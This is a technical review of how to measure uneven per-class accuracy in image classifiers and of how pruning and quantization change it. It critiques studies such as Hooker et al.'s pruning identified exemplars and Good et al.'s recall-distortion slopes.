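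In a 2010 lecture of the same title, however, Lambert and Zheng showed that, within one broad family of absolute measures, no consistent measure can give extra weight to differences near the bottom. The two networks with identical spreads illustrate why. The first has accuracies of 50, 50, 50, 50 and 100, so its error rates are 50, 50, 50, 50 and 0. Adding 20 to each error rate gives 70, 70, 70, 70 and 20, the accuracies of the second network. A measure that gives the same value for accuracies and errors, and ignores a uniform shift, must score the two networks equally, so it can't replace checking the accuracy of the worst class.

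A more recent proposal is to divide the observed inequality by the most that is possible at the same mean. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, define a normalized Gini coefficient this way. For accuracies it is

$$G^{*} = \frac{\Delta}{2\,\bar a\,(1-\bar a)}$$

which works out to the accuracy Gini plus the error Gini. It is 0.44 for the 22,000-parameter network and 0.35 for the 4.7-million-parameter one, so the small network still comes out as more unequal, but only by about a quarter. The drawback is that every network whose classes are all at either 0% or 100% gets the maximum score of 1. Permanyer and colleagues defend this on the grounds that inequality can't go any higher without changing the mean. For a classifier it seems a strange result, since a network that fails on one class in a hundred scores the same as one that fails on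 fifty.

Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, questions the demand for a single formula. It is reasonable to require that the attainment and shortfall rankings agree, but they could agree even if each used a different formula. Someone would still have to choose which ranking to start from.

For classifiers, the choice between the ratio of error rates and the difference in percentage points probably depends on how rare and how harmful errors are. In one face recognition system that Howard and colleagues describe, the false match rate ranged from about 0.001% to 0.05% across demographic groups. The difference is only about 0.05 percentage points, but one group faces about fifty times another's risk of a false match, which could lead to a wrongful arrest. The ratio is clearly the better guide there. For a network that is wrong more often than right,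 I would trust the difference more.

### How much inequality chance produces

Sampling error in the class accuracies nearly always makes a model's accuracy look more unequal across classes than it is, because chance can create a measured gap between two equally accurate classes but can't make that gap smaller than zero.

With $m$ test images per class and a true accuracy $p$, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

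$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

On CIFAR-100, where $m$ is 100, this is 4.9 points at 41.7% accuracy and 4.3 points at 75.3%. The binomial is close to a bell curve here, and two independent draws from a bell curve differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. Dividing by twice the mean gives the Gini coefficient that equal classes would show:

$$G_0 \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{\pi m p}}$$

The result is 0.067 for the smallest network and 0.032 for the largest, matching the baselines that Alnemari and colleagues report. The observed values are 3.8 and 2.7 times as high, respectively.

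It would be natural to conclude that about a quarter of the small network's measured inequality is noise, but the true share is much lower. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that it is variances that add up:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average of } \sigma_c^2$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard error for class $c$. If the class accuracies themselves roughly follow a bell curve, a mean absolute difference of 21 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19. Subtracting the sampling variance brings it down to 18.4. For the largest network, the same correction takes the standard deviation from 11.6 points to 10.8. Sampling error barely matters in this comparison.

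Bottom-5 accuracy needs more careful interpretation because it selects classes whose scores may be low partly by chance. The lowest five of 100 draws from a bell curve lie about two standard deviations below the mean on average. A network with 41.7% accuracy on every class would therefore show a bottom-5 accuracy of about 32%, and one with 75.3% on every class would show about 66%. The actual figures were 10.2% and 52.6%, which are too low for chance alone to explain, so some classes really are harder than others. But on this dataset, a bottom-5 accuracy ten points below the average would not be evidence of inequality.

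Chance can make the worst class look less accurate than it is, especially when there are many classes and few test images of each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, so a network with a true accuracy of 70% on every class would typically score below 50% on its worst class, though its expected accuracy on new images of that class would still be 70%. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the test images to find the worst classes and the other half to measure accuracy on them.

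Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split into between 5 and 150 equal groups and tried six measures of spread, including the gap, the ratio and the variance. All six exaggerated the differences, more so as the groups got smaller. This can mislead anyone who compares attributes with different numbers of groups, such as age and language.

They also tested a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns over $50,000. Some groups in the test data were tiny, and the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of it. By the ordinary variance, the share of high earners the model identified clearly differed between racial groups and between age groups. After correction, they could no longer rule out that the shares were equal.

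Subtracting sampling noise once is not enough when researchers estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, as they often do. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the result, and each redraw adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated groups that were truly equal and found that the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the noise once. When they subtracted both layers, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

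### Levelling down

These measures can fall when a classifier gets worse overall and no better on its weakest class. Suppose the animal classifier changes so that it gets 50 photographs right for each of cows, horses, dogs and cats, and still 10 for foxes. It now gets 90 more photographs wrong, but the gap falls from 80 points to 40, the standard deviation from 28 points to 16, the Gini coefficient from 0.253 to 0.152, and the Gini coefficient of errors from 0.38 to 0.11.

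Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down and argue that it is widespread in research on fair machine learning. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can change some of its least confident "low risk" answers for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If the false alarms become too many before the gap closes, the developers can close the rest of it by changing some white patients' answers from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients then go untreated, and no Black patient is better off.

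Enforcing equality can make the better-served group worse off without anyone intending it. The methods usually select the most accurate model whose groups score about the same. Changing an answer reduces expected accuracy least where the model is least confident, and both groups contain such cases. The way to equalize scores with the least loss of accuracy is therefore often to raise one group's score a little and lower the other's a little. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the better-served group did worse in both. They concede that these examples alone don't establish whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods lowered the average recall of every group.

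Papers usually report only the difference between two groups' recall, which doesn't show which group's recall changed. Howard and colleagues note the extreme case of a face recognition system that treats all groups exactly alike but is useless, because it declares every pair of photographs a mismatch.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether equality achieved by levelling down has any value. For a strict egalitarian, who cares about equality alone, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reject such a policy. The case for equality in itself is even weaker when the classes are things, because an oak is not wronged if the network is more accurate on maples. It matters whether the people who depend on a class get right answers, and levelling down never helps them.

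Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to set a minimum instead, for example that the program must catch at least a given share of cancers in every group. They call this a minimum rate constraint. Making the program worse for one group doesn't help another group meet the minimum.

### The case for watching the worst class

Maximin is the rule of choosing whichever option is best for the worst-off, an idea that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, write it for a model with parameters $\theta$ and $K$ groups as

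$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \min_{k}\ \text{ACC}_k(\theta)$$

where $\text{ACC}_k$ is the accuracy on group $k$. The rule applies equally to classes. Since no accuracy exceeds 100%, a high minimum also limits inequality. If the worst class is at 80%, no two classes can be more than 20 points apart. The reverse isn't true, as classes with no gap between them may all be at 10%.

Worst-class accuracy is also useful for a practical reason that doesn't depend on a theory of justice. A developer rarely knows how common each class will be where people use the device. Aggregate accuracy is a weighted average of class accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, whatever the mixture. As long as the images within each class resemble the test images, worst-class accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy in use, even for a sensor in a forest full of oaks.

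Taken literally, maximin is too extreme, because a one-point gain on the worst of 100 classes would justify a 30-point loss on each of the other 99. Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the worse-off but still counts everyone else. Bottom-5 accuracy is a crude step toward prioritarianism, and it is less noisy than the accuracy of a single class.

A more difficult objection is that the class with the lowest accuracy may score low because of errors in its labels. If a fifth of the test images in a class have the wrong label, a perfect network would score only 80% on it. The effect can be large, as it was for the worst ImageNet class in the study by Cui and colleagues. Training to raise the lowest class accuracy could then teach the network to reproduce labelling mistakes. Li and colleagues describe outliers as a key risk of worst-case training, and add a step that tries to find and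 remove them.

Some classes are ambiguous even with perfect labels. If five kinds of tree look identical in a 32×32 image, the lowest accuracy among them can't be above 20%. Under the maximin rule, a network that guesses at random among the five scores far better than one that always answers "maple", although neither can tell the trees apart.

Bad labels and blurry images are a weaker objection when the question is how shrinking a network affects accuracy, because they are the same for the large network and the small one. If a class falls from 60% to 5%, the small network has lost accuracy that the data allowed, whereas a class that stays at 16% shows no such loss. In either case, it helps to check the mislabelled and ambiguous images by hand before drawing conclusions.

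### Which figures to report together

With ten classes or fewer, the best report is simply the accuracy of every class, before and after compression, with the number of test images and the variation between seeds. For a hundred or a thousand classes, people will want a summary as well. I would include:

- mean accuracy, and macro-F1 if some classes are rare
- worst-class and bottom-5 accuracy, with the names of the classes
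- the standard deviation or mean absolute difference, in percentage points
- the Gini coefficient of both accuracy and errors, if the report uses Gini coefficients at all
- the values that equally accurate classes would produce by chance.

*Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* reports that public health reviews typically recommend giving both absolute and relative measures of inequality, but many studies rely on relative measures alone.

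Studies of compression also need a measure of change, such as a group's "excessive loss", which is how much its average loss rises after pruning. The names of the classes matter because two networks can have the same worst-class accuracy and the same spread but fail on different classes. If one replaced the other in a device, the summary figures would not change, but the device could stop recognising the class its owner bought it to detect.

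## ImageNet networks after pruning and quantization

Hooker and colleagues describe their 2019 study, which they later revised, as the first to look at how compression affects individual classes and images. They started with full-size networks, unlike Alnemari and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each setting, each time from new random weights, to separate the effects of compression from chance differences between runs.

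The researchers pruned networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were gone, which let the remaining weights adapt. They quantized networks only after training, so the weights couldn't adapt, and tried three kinds of rounding: 16-bit floating-point weights, 8-bit integer weights ("dynamic range"), and 8-bit integers throughout the calculation ("fixed-point").

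### A significance test for every class

If compression affected all classes evenly, each class would lose as many percentage points as the network as a whole. This is the null hypothesis of the study. For class accuracy $a_c$, aggregate accuracy $A$ and compression level $t$, with 0 for no compression, it is

$$a_c^{(t)} - A^{(t)} = a_c^{(0)} - A^{(0)}$$

So if the aggregate falls from 76.7% to 72.6%, a class that started at 80% should end near 76%.

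Each network has one value of $a_c - A$ for each class, which makes 30 values from compressed networks and 30 from uncompressed ones. Hooker and colleagues compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both sets vary equally:

$$t_{\text{Welch}} = \frac{\bar d_t - \bar d_0}{\sqrt{(s_t^2 + s_0^2)/30}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of a set and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the null hypothesis were true, a value above about 2 or below about −2 would occur less than 5% of the time. The researchers counted any class with such a value as disproportionately affected.

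| Compression | Top-1 accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images whose majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
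| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

(Another table in the paper has somewhat different class counts, such as 582 instead of 637 at 90% sparsity, but the pattern is the same.)

Running 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant results even if compression had no effect. Hooker and colleagues don't mention any correction for this. The 58 classes for 16-bit rounding are about what chance would give, and the 68 at 30% sparsity are not far above that. If the tests were independent, the count would typically vary by about seven around 50, but the tests all use the same 60 networks, so the real variation is probably larger.

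Chance can't explain the results at high sparsity. At most about 50 of the 637 flagged classes are likely to be false positives, and the same is true of the 372 classes flagged at 70% sparsity. Probably more than half of the classes flagged in each 8-bit network (119 and 144) really shifted, but the test can't identify which ones.

The researchers also pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy shifted significantly for one of the ten classes at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. The researchers suspect that even a heavily pruned network has enough weights for ten classes of tiny images. They may be right, but ten tests would flag at least one class 40% of the time by chance, so these results are weak evidence of any effect.

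### How much a significant shift matters

A shift can be statistically significant but very small. Suppose accuracy on some class, relative to the aggregate, varies by three points from seed to seed. With 30 networks in each group, the test would detect a shift of about 1.6 points. That is less than the two points contributed by each of the class's 50 test images. The count of 637 classes therefore includes an unknown number whose change nobody using the network would notice.

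The null hypothesis is also rather strict. At 90% sparsity, the error rate rises from 23.3% to 27.4%, so the network makes about 17% more errors. If errors grew by that proportion in every class, a class with 95% accuracy would lose 0.9 points and a class with 40% accuracy would lose 10.5. Both losses are far from the average of 4.1 points, so the test would tend to flag both classes even though their errors grew by the same proportion.

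A null hypothesis that each class keeps its *ratio* to the average accuracy would fit this case even worse. Under it, every class would lose about 5% of its accuracy, or 5.1 points for the easy class and 2.1 for the hard one. Rejecting either hypothesis shows that the loss is uneven on a particular scale, but not that pruning hurts certain classes more for reasons other than their initial difficulty.

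Hooker and colleagues go further and write that compressed networks appear to "cannibalize" a small subset of classes to preserve overall accuracy. Their evidence is that the average fall was far larger than the average rise, so the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains. But they measured rises and falls relative to the change in overall accuracy. At 90% sparsity, a class that lost one point counts as a gain of three, because the whole network lost four. The figures fit a simpler account in which most classes lose a little and some lose a lot, without any class gaining at another's expense. The affected classes at 90% sparsity also number 637 out of 1,000, which is not a small subset.

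### Images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues also looked for the individual images that pruning affects. They compared the label that the 30 unpruned networks most often gave an image with the label that the 30 pruned networks most often gave it. If the two labels differ, the image is a *pruning identified exemplar*, or PIE. For example, an image is a PIE if 20 unpruned networks label it a canoe and 18 pruned ones label it a paddle. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so a developer can find PIEs in unlabelled data.

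PIEs made up 3.6% of the test images at 30% sparsity and 10.3% at 90% sparsity. The unpruned network correctly classified 39.8% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity, compared with 76.8% of all images and 81.2% of those that weren't PIEs. The researchers conclude that pruning mostly affects images that were already difficult.

This is probably correct, but the definition of a PIE produces much of the contrast. At least one of the two majority labels is wrong on every PIE, because they differ and can't both be right. If both majorities were equally accurate on these images, neither could be right on more than half of them. An accuracy of 39.8% is much less striking compared with that ceiling of about 50% than with 76.8%.

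A more serious problem is that some PIEs might appear without any pruning, since networks that differ only in their random seed often disagree. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found that pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with 92% accuracy disagreed on 8% of images. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of the training data, the networks still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order.

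Taking the majority vote of 30 networks removes much but not all of this noise. If networks of the same kind label an image "canoe" 55% of the time and "paddle" 45% of the time, the majorities of two groups of 30 will differ in about 40% of cases. Hacohen and colleagues compared which ImageNet images two collections of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and found a correlation of 0.99. Even with a correlation that high, thousands of the 50,000 images could be near-ties.

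An obvious control would compare 30 unpruned networks with 30 other unpruned networks. Hooker and colleagues don't report one, but their comparison of 16-bit networks with the baseline is close to it. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted a trained ResNet-50 to 16-bit numbers and found that its answer changed on only 10 of 7,854 images, or 0.13%. Hooker and colleagues found 2,019 PIEs with 16-bit rounding, or 4% of the test set, which is more than rounding can plausibly explain. They write that they trained a separate population of networks for each compression method, so most of the 2,019 are presumably images on which two groups of essentially uncompressed networks disagree. The 58 significant classes support this reading. If the 16-bit networks had been copies of the baseline networks, their class accuracies would have been almost identical and the test would have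 flagged hardly any classes.

Pruning to 30% sparsity produced fewer PIEs than the background level of about 2,000, and pruning to 50% produced only about 170 more than that level. The excess was about 1,050 at 70% sparsity and about 3,100 at 90%. Heavy pruning clearly changes how networks classify some images, but although PIEs appear at every level of compression, they also appear without any compression.

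This may also explain why the unpruned network was less accurate on the PIEs from light pruning (26% at 30% sparsity) than on those from heavy pruning (40% at 90%). The PIEs from light pruning seem to be mainly images on which networks were already split between several labels. Heavy pruning also affects images that unpruned networks classified correctly.

### Is a changed label a harm?

To find out what PIEs look like, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images to 85 volunteers from an industry research lab. Half were PIEs, and the volunteers didn't know which. According to the 2019 version of the study, the volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 22% of PIEs and 12% of other images. They found several objects in 62% of PIEs and 40% of the others. The largest difference was in images that require a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab. These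 made up 41% of PIEs and 7% of the others (44% and 9% in a revised version). Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups.

If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other may be marked wrong without being any less useful, so some of the measured loss is probably harmless. But anyone who needs to tell the two crab species apart is worse off if the pruned network can't, even if the distinction is hard. The study doesn't separate the PIEs that pruning made wrong from those it made right and those that went from one wrong label to another, so it doesn't show how the bad labels are distributed among these groups.

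The drop in accuracy at 90% sparsity amounts to 2,040 images. If the majority vote lost as much accuracy as the individual networks did, at least that many of the 5,136 PIEs went from right to wrong. At 30% sparsity, the drop is only 110 images, compared with 1,819 PIEs. Nearly all of the changes there were either between two wrong labels or cancelled by an opposite change elsewhere, so it would be hard to call them harm.

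Pruning does more harm when the images are of poor quality. Pruning to 90% sparsity reduced the network's accuracy on clean images by 5% in relative terms. The relative loss was 8% on images with altered brightness and 40% on images that the researchers had covered in random specks, where accuracy fell from 42% to 25%. Test images are usually cleaner than those a cheap camera records, so even the aggregate figure can understate the damage.

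Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues applied the method to text in *As easy as PIE* (2025). They trained 9,840 language models, either BERT or the older BiLSTM, using eight pruning methods and 30 starting points per setting. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When a fifth of BERT's weights were removed, 3% to 8% of the sentence pairs were PIEs, depending on the pruning method.

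The main conclusion is that most of the accuracy lost to pruning is lost on PIEs. This is nearly true by definition, because any image or text whose majority label goes from right to wrong is a PIE. A more useful finding is that, in two document collections where some topics are much rarer than others, PIEs were spread over the classes roughly in proportion to class size, except in the most common topics. PIEs also tended to be longer texts with more difficult words. In these data, at least, pruning changed the answers on hard examples more than on rare classes.

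### Pruning against quantization

Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization causes far less uneven damage than pruning. Their comparison is with pruning to 50% sparsity, which shifted 170 classes, more than any of the three kinds of quantization did. They also write that all three produced fewer PIEs, but their table lists 2,193 for both 50% sparsity and dynamic-range quantization.

The conclusion holds when the two methods are compared at equal storage, but it may not hold for other comparisons. Pruning would have to remove about 75% of the weights to save as much storage as 8-bit rounding. Removing only 70% already shifted 372 classes, about three times as many as 8-bit rounding did.

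The ranking reverses when the methods are compared at equal accuracy. Fixed-point rounding and pruning to 30% sparsity both left the network with 76.46% accuracy, but rounding shifted 119 classes and pruning 68. Rounding also produced slightly more PIEs, though both counts are near the background level. On these figures, quantization is the better choice for a developer with a fixed amount of storage, but it doesn't affect individual classes any less than pruning does for the same loss of accuracy.

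The result also doesn't hold for every network. Rane converted several trained networks to 8 bits using the default recipes of four software packages. ResNet-50 lost 0.2 to 1.9 points of accuracy on a test set drawn from twenty ImageNet classes. MobileNetV3, a compact design for phones, lost 2.6 to 55 points, and the equally compact EfficientNet-B0 lost 9 to 84. Rane expects that tuned recipes would do less damage, but the networks best suited to small devices seem to lose the most accuracy from rounding.

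Below 8 bits, rounding a tiny part of a network can sharply reduce its accuracy. *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops* (2026) reports that rounding 0.03% of EfficientNet-B0's weights, all in an early stage, to 3 bits cut its accuracy by 48 points. Keeping 0.34% of the weights at 8 bits raised accuracy by 43 points when the rest were rounded to 4 bits, but only from 0.3% to 6.8% when the rest were rounded to 3 bits. Researchers have also tried mixed precision, which gives different layers different numbers of bits, to make medical classifiers fairer.

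### Decisions that flip while accuracy holds

Work from 2026 explains why rounding can change many of a network's answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose rounding moves the score of every class by at most $\eta$. The winning score can then fall by $\eta$ while the runner-up rises by $\eta$, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than

$$2\eta$$

If the two highest scores are 5.0 and 4.6, for example, rounding errors of up to 0.1 in each score can't change the predicted class, but errors of 0.3 can.

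Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, took a small CIFAR-10 network that was 70% accurate and rounded its weights to 6 bits. This lowered its accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of its answers. It changed 24.5% of the answers on images where the network's top answer had the narrowest lead. If those images were a fifth of the test set, as in Kiselev's smaller experiments, they accounted for about nine in ten of the changes.

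One 8-bit version of Rane's ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the answers, or 320 images, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the changes largely cancelled out. The 8-bit version corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The remaining 104 or so answers must have changed from one wrong label to another. In a typical case from another 8-bit version, the original network gave a picture a 14% chance of being a golden retriever and a 12% chance of being a cocker spaniel, and the 8-bit network reversed the order.

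Language models show the same pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* examines models that judge which of two answers is better, and treats the rounding error in a model's lead $m$ as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a flip is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With no lead, the chance is 50%, and with a lead of $2\sigma$ it is about 2%. As *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports, rounding one judge to 4 bits reversed 6.4% of its decisions, with 96 changes for the better and 94 for the worse.

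These studies counted flipped answers but didn't measure the accuracy of each class, so they don't settle whether the flips hurt some classes more than others. That could happen if rounding slightly lowered the golden retriever score on every picture. The network would then misclassify some retrievers it used to get right and correctly classify some spaniels it used to call retrievers, and its total accuracy would barely change. This resembles the tie between maple and oak in a very small network, except that here the rounding breaks the tie.

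The class that a quantized network predicts for an image may depend on which small sample of images the software happened to use to set its rounding ranges. When Rane drew two different samples of 256 images for the same ResNet-50 and the same recipe, the two 8-bit versions disagreed on 3.4% of the test images, nearly as often as either disagreed with the original. Averaging over 30 networks, as Hooker and colleagues did, would hide much of this variation. Their 8-bit networks had 74 to 174 more PIEs than the 16-bit ones, or at most 0.35% of the test set, whereas individual 8-bit networks in Rane's tests differed from their originals on at least 2.4% of the images. The average is the right figure for comparing compression methods, but it doesn't show how much the predictions of the single network on a device will change.

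Narrow leads are easy to detect, so many of the flips can be caught. Rane picked the 200 training images on which the original network had the narrowest lead and checked whether conversion changed the predicted label on any of them. The check flagged all 40 converted image classifiers whose answers changed on at least 0.5% of the test set, and none of the exact conversions.

Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, sent the quarter of inputs with the narrowest lead to the full-precision network while the classifier was running, and used the rounded network for the rest. This recovered 85% to 93% of the lost accuracy with an estimated 47% of the computation needed to use full precision throughout. A microcontroller too small to hold the full-precision network would have to send those inputs to another machine.

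## Pruning when every class has the same number of examples

Pruning may harm a class because it is rare, because it is hard, or both. To rule out rarity, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, used datasets whose classes are equal or nearly equal in size. They suspected that pruning would still widen the accuracy gaps between classes, with weak classes falling further below the average and strong ones rising further above it. Heavy pruning did this, but light pruning narrowed the gaps.

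### From recall balance to a slope

Good and colleagues start from the *recall balance*, which is a class's accuracy minus the aggregate accuracy. Dividing it by the aggregate gives the *normalized recall balance*:

$$\bar B_c = \frac{a_c - A}{A}$$

In their example, a network has 90% accuracy on one class and 70% on another, so its aggregate accuracy is 80%. Pruning lowers the two classes to 70% and 50%, and the aggregate to 60%. The recall balances are 10 and −10 points before and after pruning. The normalized balances grow from 1/8 to 1/6 in size because the same 10 points are divided by a smaller aggregate accuracy. The *intensification ratio* is the normalized balance after pruning divided by the one before, which is 4/3 for both classes here.

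The researchers count this as a greater disparity, and note that 50% accuracy on one of two classes is no better than guessing. But both classes lost 20 points, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean the weaker class lost more.

The ratio is also erratic for classes close to the average. One ResNet-32 had an aggregate accuracy of 90.26% and an accuracy of 90.3% on a certain class. After pruning, the class was about 3% below the average, which gave it a ratio of −64. To avoid such outliers, the researchers plotted each class's normalized balance after pruning against its balance before, and fitted a straight line through the origin. With $t$ for the level of pruning, the slope of the line is

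$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_c \bar B_c^{(0)}\,\bar B_c^{(t)}}{\sum_c \bigl(\bar B_c^{(0)}\bigr)^2}$$

The slope is a weighted average of the intensification ratios, with the most weight on classes whose accuracy is far from the average. A slope above 1 means that the normalized gaps widened. Multiplying the slope by $A^{(t)}/A^{(0)}$ gives the slope for gaps measured in percentage points. In the two-class example, this is 4/3 × 60/80 = 1, so the gaps in percentage points did not change.

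### Light and heavy pruning

The researchers trained 30 networks for each combination of design and dataset. They used LeNet5, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes). They used ResNets of five depths, from 20 to 110 layers, for CIFAR-10, and the 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100. They pruned each network to five levels and then trained it further. They mainly used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero.

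They then calculated a 99% confidence interval for the average slope in each setting. Below, "narrower" means that the whole interval was under 1, "wider" that it was over 1, and "unclear" that it included 1.

| Weights removed | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | narrower | narrower | narrower | unclear | wider |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet5 | narrower | unclear | unclear | wider | wider |
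| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | narrower | unclear | wider | wider | wider |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | narrower | narrower | wider | wider | wider |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | narrower | narrower | wider | wider | wider |

The next table shows the size of the effect for a ResNet-56 that was 89.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 before pruning. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and slopes.

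| Weights removed | Accuracy | Slope | Slope in percentage points | Errors relative to unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.99 |

Heavy pruning also widens the gaps in percentage points, so dividing by a smaller average doesn't fully explain the result. On the fitted line, a class that starts 10 points below the average ends up about 16 points below it at 98% sparsity.

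However, errors grow proportionally faster than the gaps. The error rate of the class that started 10 points below average rises from 21% to 37%, a factor of 1.8. For a class that started 5 points above average, it rises from 5.7% to 13.4%, a factor of 2.4. As in the study of 90 networks, which class pruning hurts more depends on whether one compares right answers or wrong ones.

### Smaller networks and harder datasets

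At 95% and 98% sparsity, the slope was generally steeper for shallower ResNets. The differences between neighbouring depths were statistically significant, except between 56 and 110 layers. The paper's abstract correctly links the effect to less complex models, but its conclusion gives "greater model complexity" as a cause, which is the reverse of the result.

Network size also confounds the comparison, because removing 98% of a small network leaves fewer weights than removing 98% of a large one. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights and ResNet-110 about 1.7 million, so ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity and ResNet-110 at 98% keep similar numbers, about 27,000 and 34,000. The standard deviation of class accuracies, calculated from the variances that Good and colleagues report, is 7.5 points for the pruned ResNet-20 and 11.6 for the pruned ResNet-110. How unequal the class accuracies are therefore depends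 on how the network reached its final size as well as on how many weights remain.

(Some of the reported variances can't be right. The one for CIFAR-100 is 0.0004, but with 100 test images per class, sampling error alone would produce about 0.002. The CIFAR-10 figures for magnitude pruning are consistent with the slopes.)

There is less evidence about how the dataset affects the slope. With the same ResNet-56 design, slopes were steeper on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at 95% and 98% sparsity. Slopes were mostly lower on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at moderate sparsity, but those networks were LeNets, so either the easier images or the different design could be responsible.

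### Does light pruning itself narrow the gaps?

Good and colleagues call the narrowing of accuracy differences between classes a corrective effect and recommend moderate pruning partly because of it. At 50% sparsity, the standard deviation of ResNet-56's class accuracies on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 6.2 percentage points to 5.8.

The extra training could be the cause, though, because the researchers don't report results for unpruned networks trained further in the same way. The original networks may not have been fully trained, since ResNet-110 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-20 before pruning (88.9% against 89.6%), and deeper ResNets normally do better on CIFAR-10.

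The problem is clearer in a supplementary experiment with CHIP, a method that removes whole channels. After CHIP removed 43% of the weights, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.4% and the slope fell to 0.52. Losing weights is unlikely to have caused a gain of nearly five points. Errors fell by 42% and the gaps in percentage points by 46%, which is close to what would happen if every class lost the same share of its errors.

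Another supplementary experiment is a better test. It used the lottery ticket method, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values before training and trains again. Every round had 30,000 training steps, so the sparser networks didn't get longer training. The slope still fell to 0.93 at 74% sparsity, and rose above 1 only at 93%. These results come from just ten networks and have no confidence intervals, but light pruning probably does narrow the gaps by a few percent.

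*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) reports that pruning generally reduced the gap between common and rare classes in networks that learn by comparing images instead of from labels. This result is only loosely comparable to the others in this section because the classes were deliberately unequal in size.

### Randomly pruned networks

Since the slope can exceed 1 merely because the average falls, Good and colleagues looked for a case in which accuracy fell without that result. They removed weights at random from the same ResNet-56 networks and trained them further:

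| Weights removed at random | Accuracy | Slope | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.5% | −1.40 | 3.7% |
| 75% | 63.1% | −0.76 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 58.6% | −0.97 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 53.2% | −1.19 | 2.9% |
| 98% | 43.0% | −0.99 | 1.4% |

The slopes are all negative, and the researchers conclude that reduced accuracy alone doesn't lead to intensification. The networks were still far more accurate than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, but their original ranking of classes had almost disappeared. The fitted line explains less than 4% of the variation in normalized balances here, compared with 87% to 98% under magnitude pruning.

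The gaps between classes grew much larger. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. At 50% sparsity, the correlation is about −0.19 and the slope is −1.40, so the normalized balances were about seven times as spread out as before pruning. The reported variances also rose from 0.0038 to between 0.13 and 0.23, which is a rise in standard deviation from 6 points to between 36 and 48. The highest figure is close to the maximum possible at 43% accuracy and may be too high, but there is little doubt that the spread increased.

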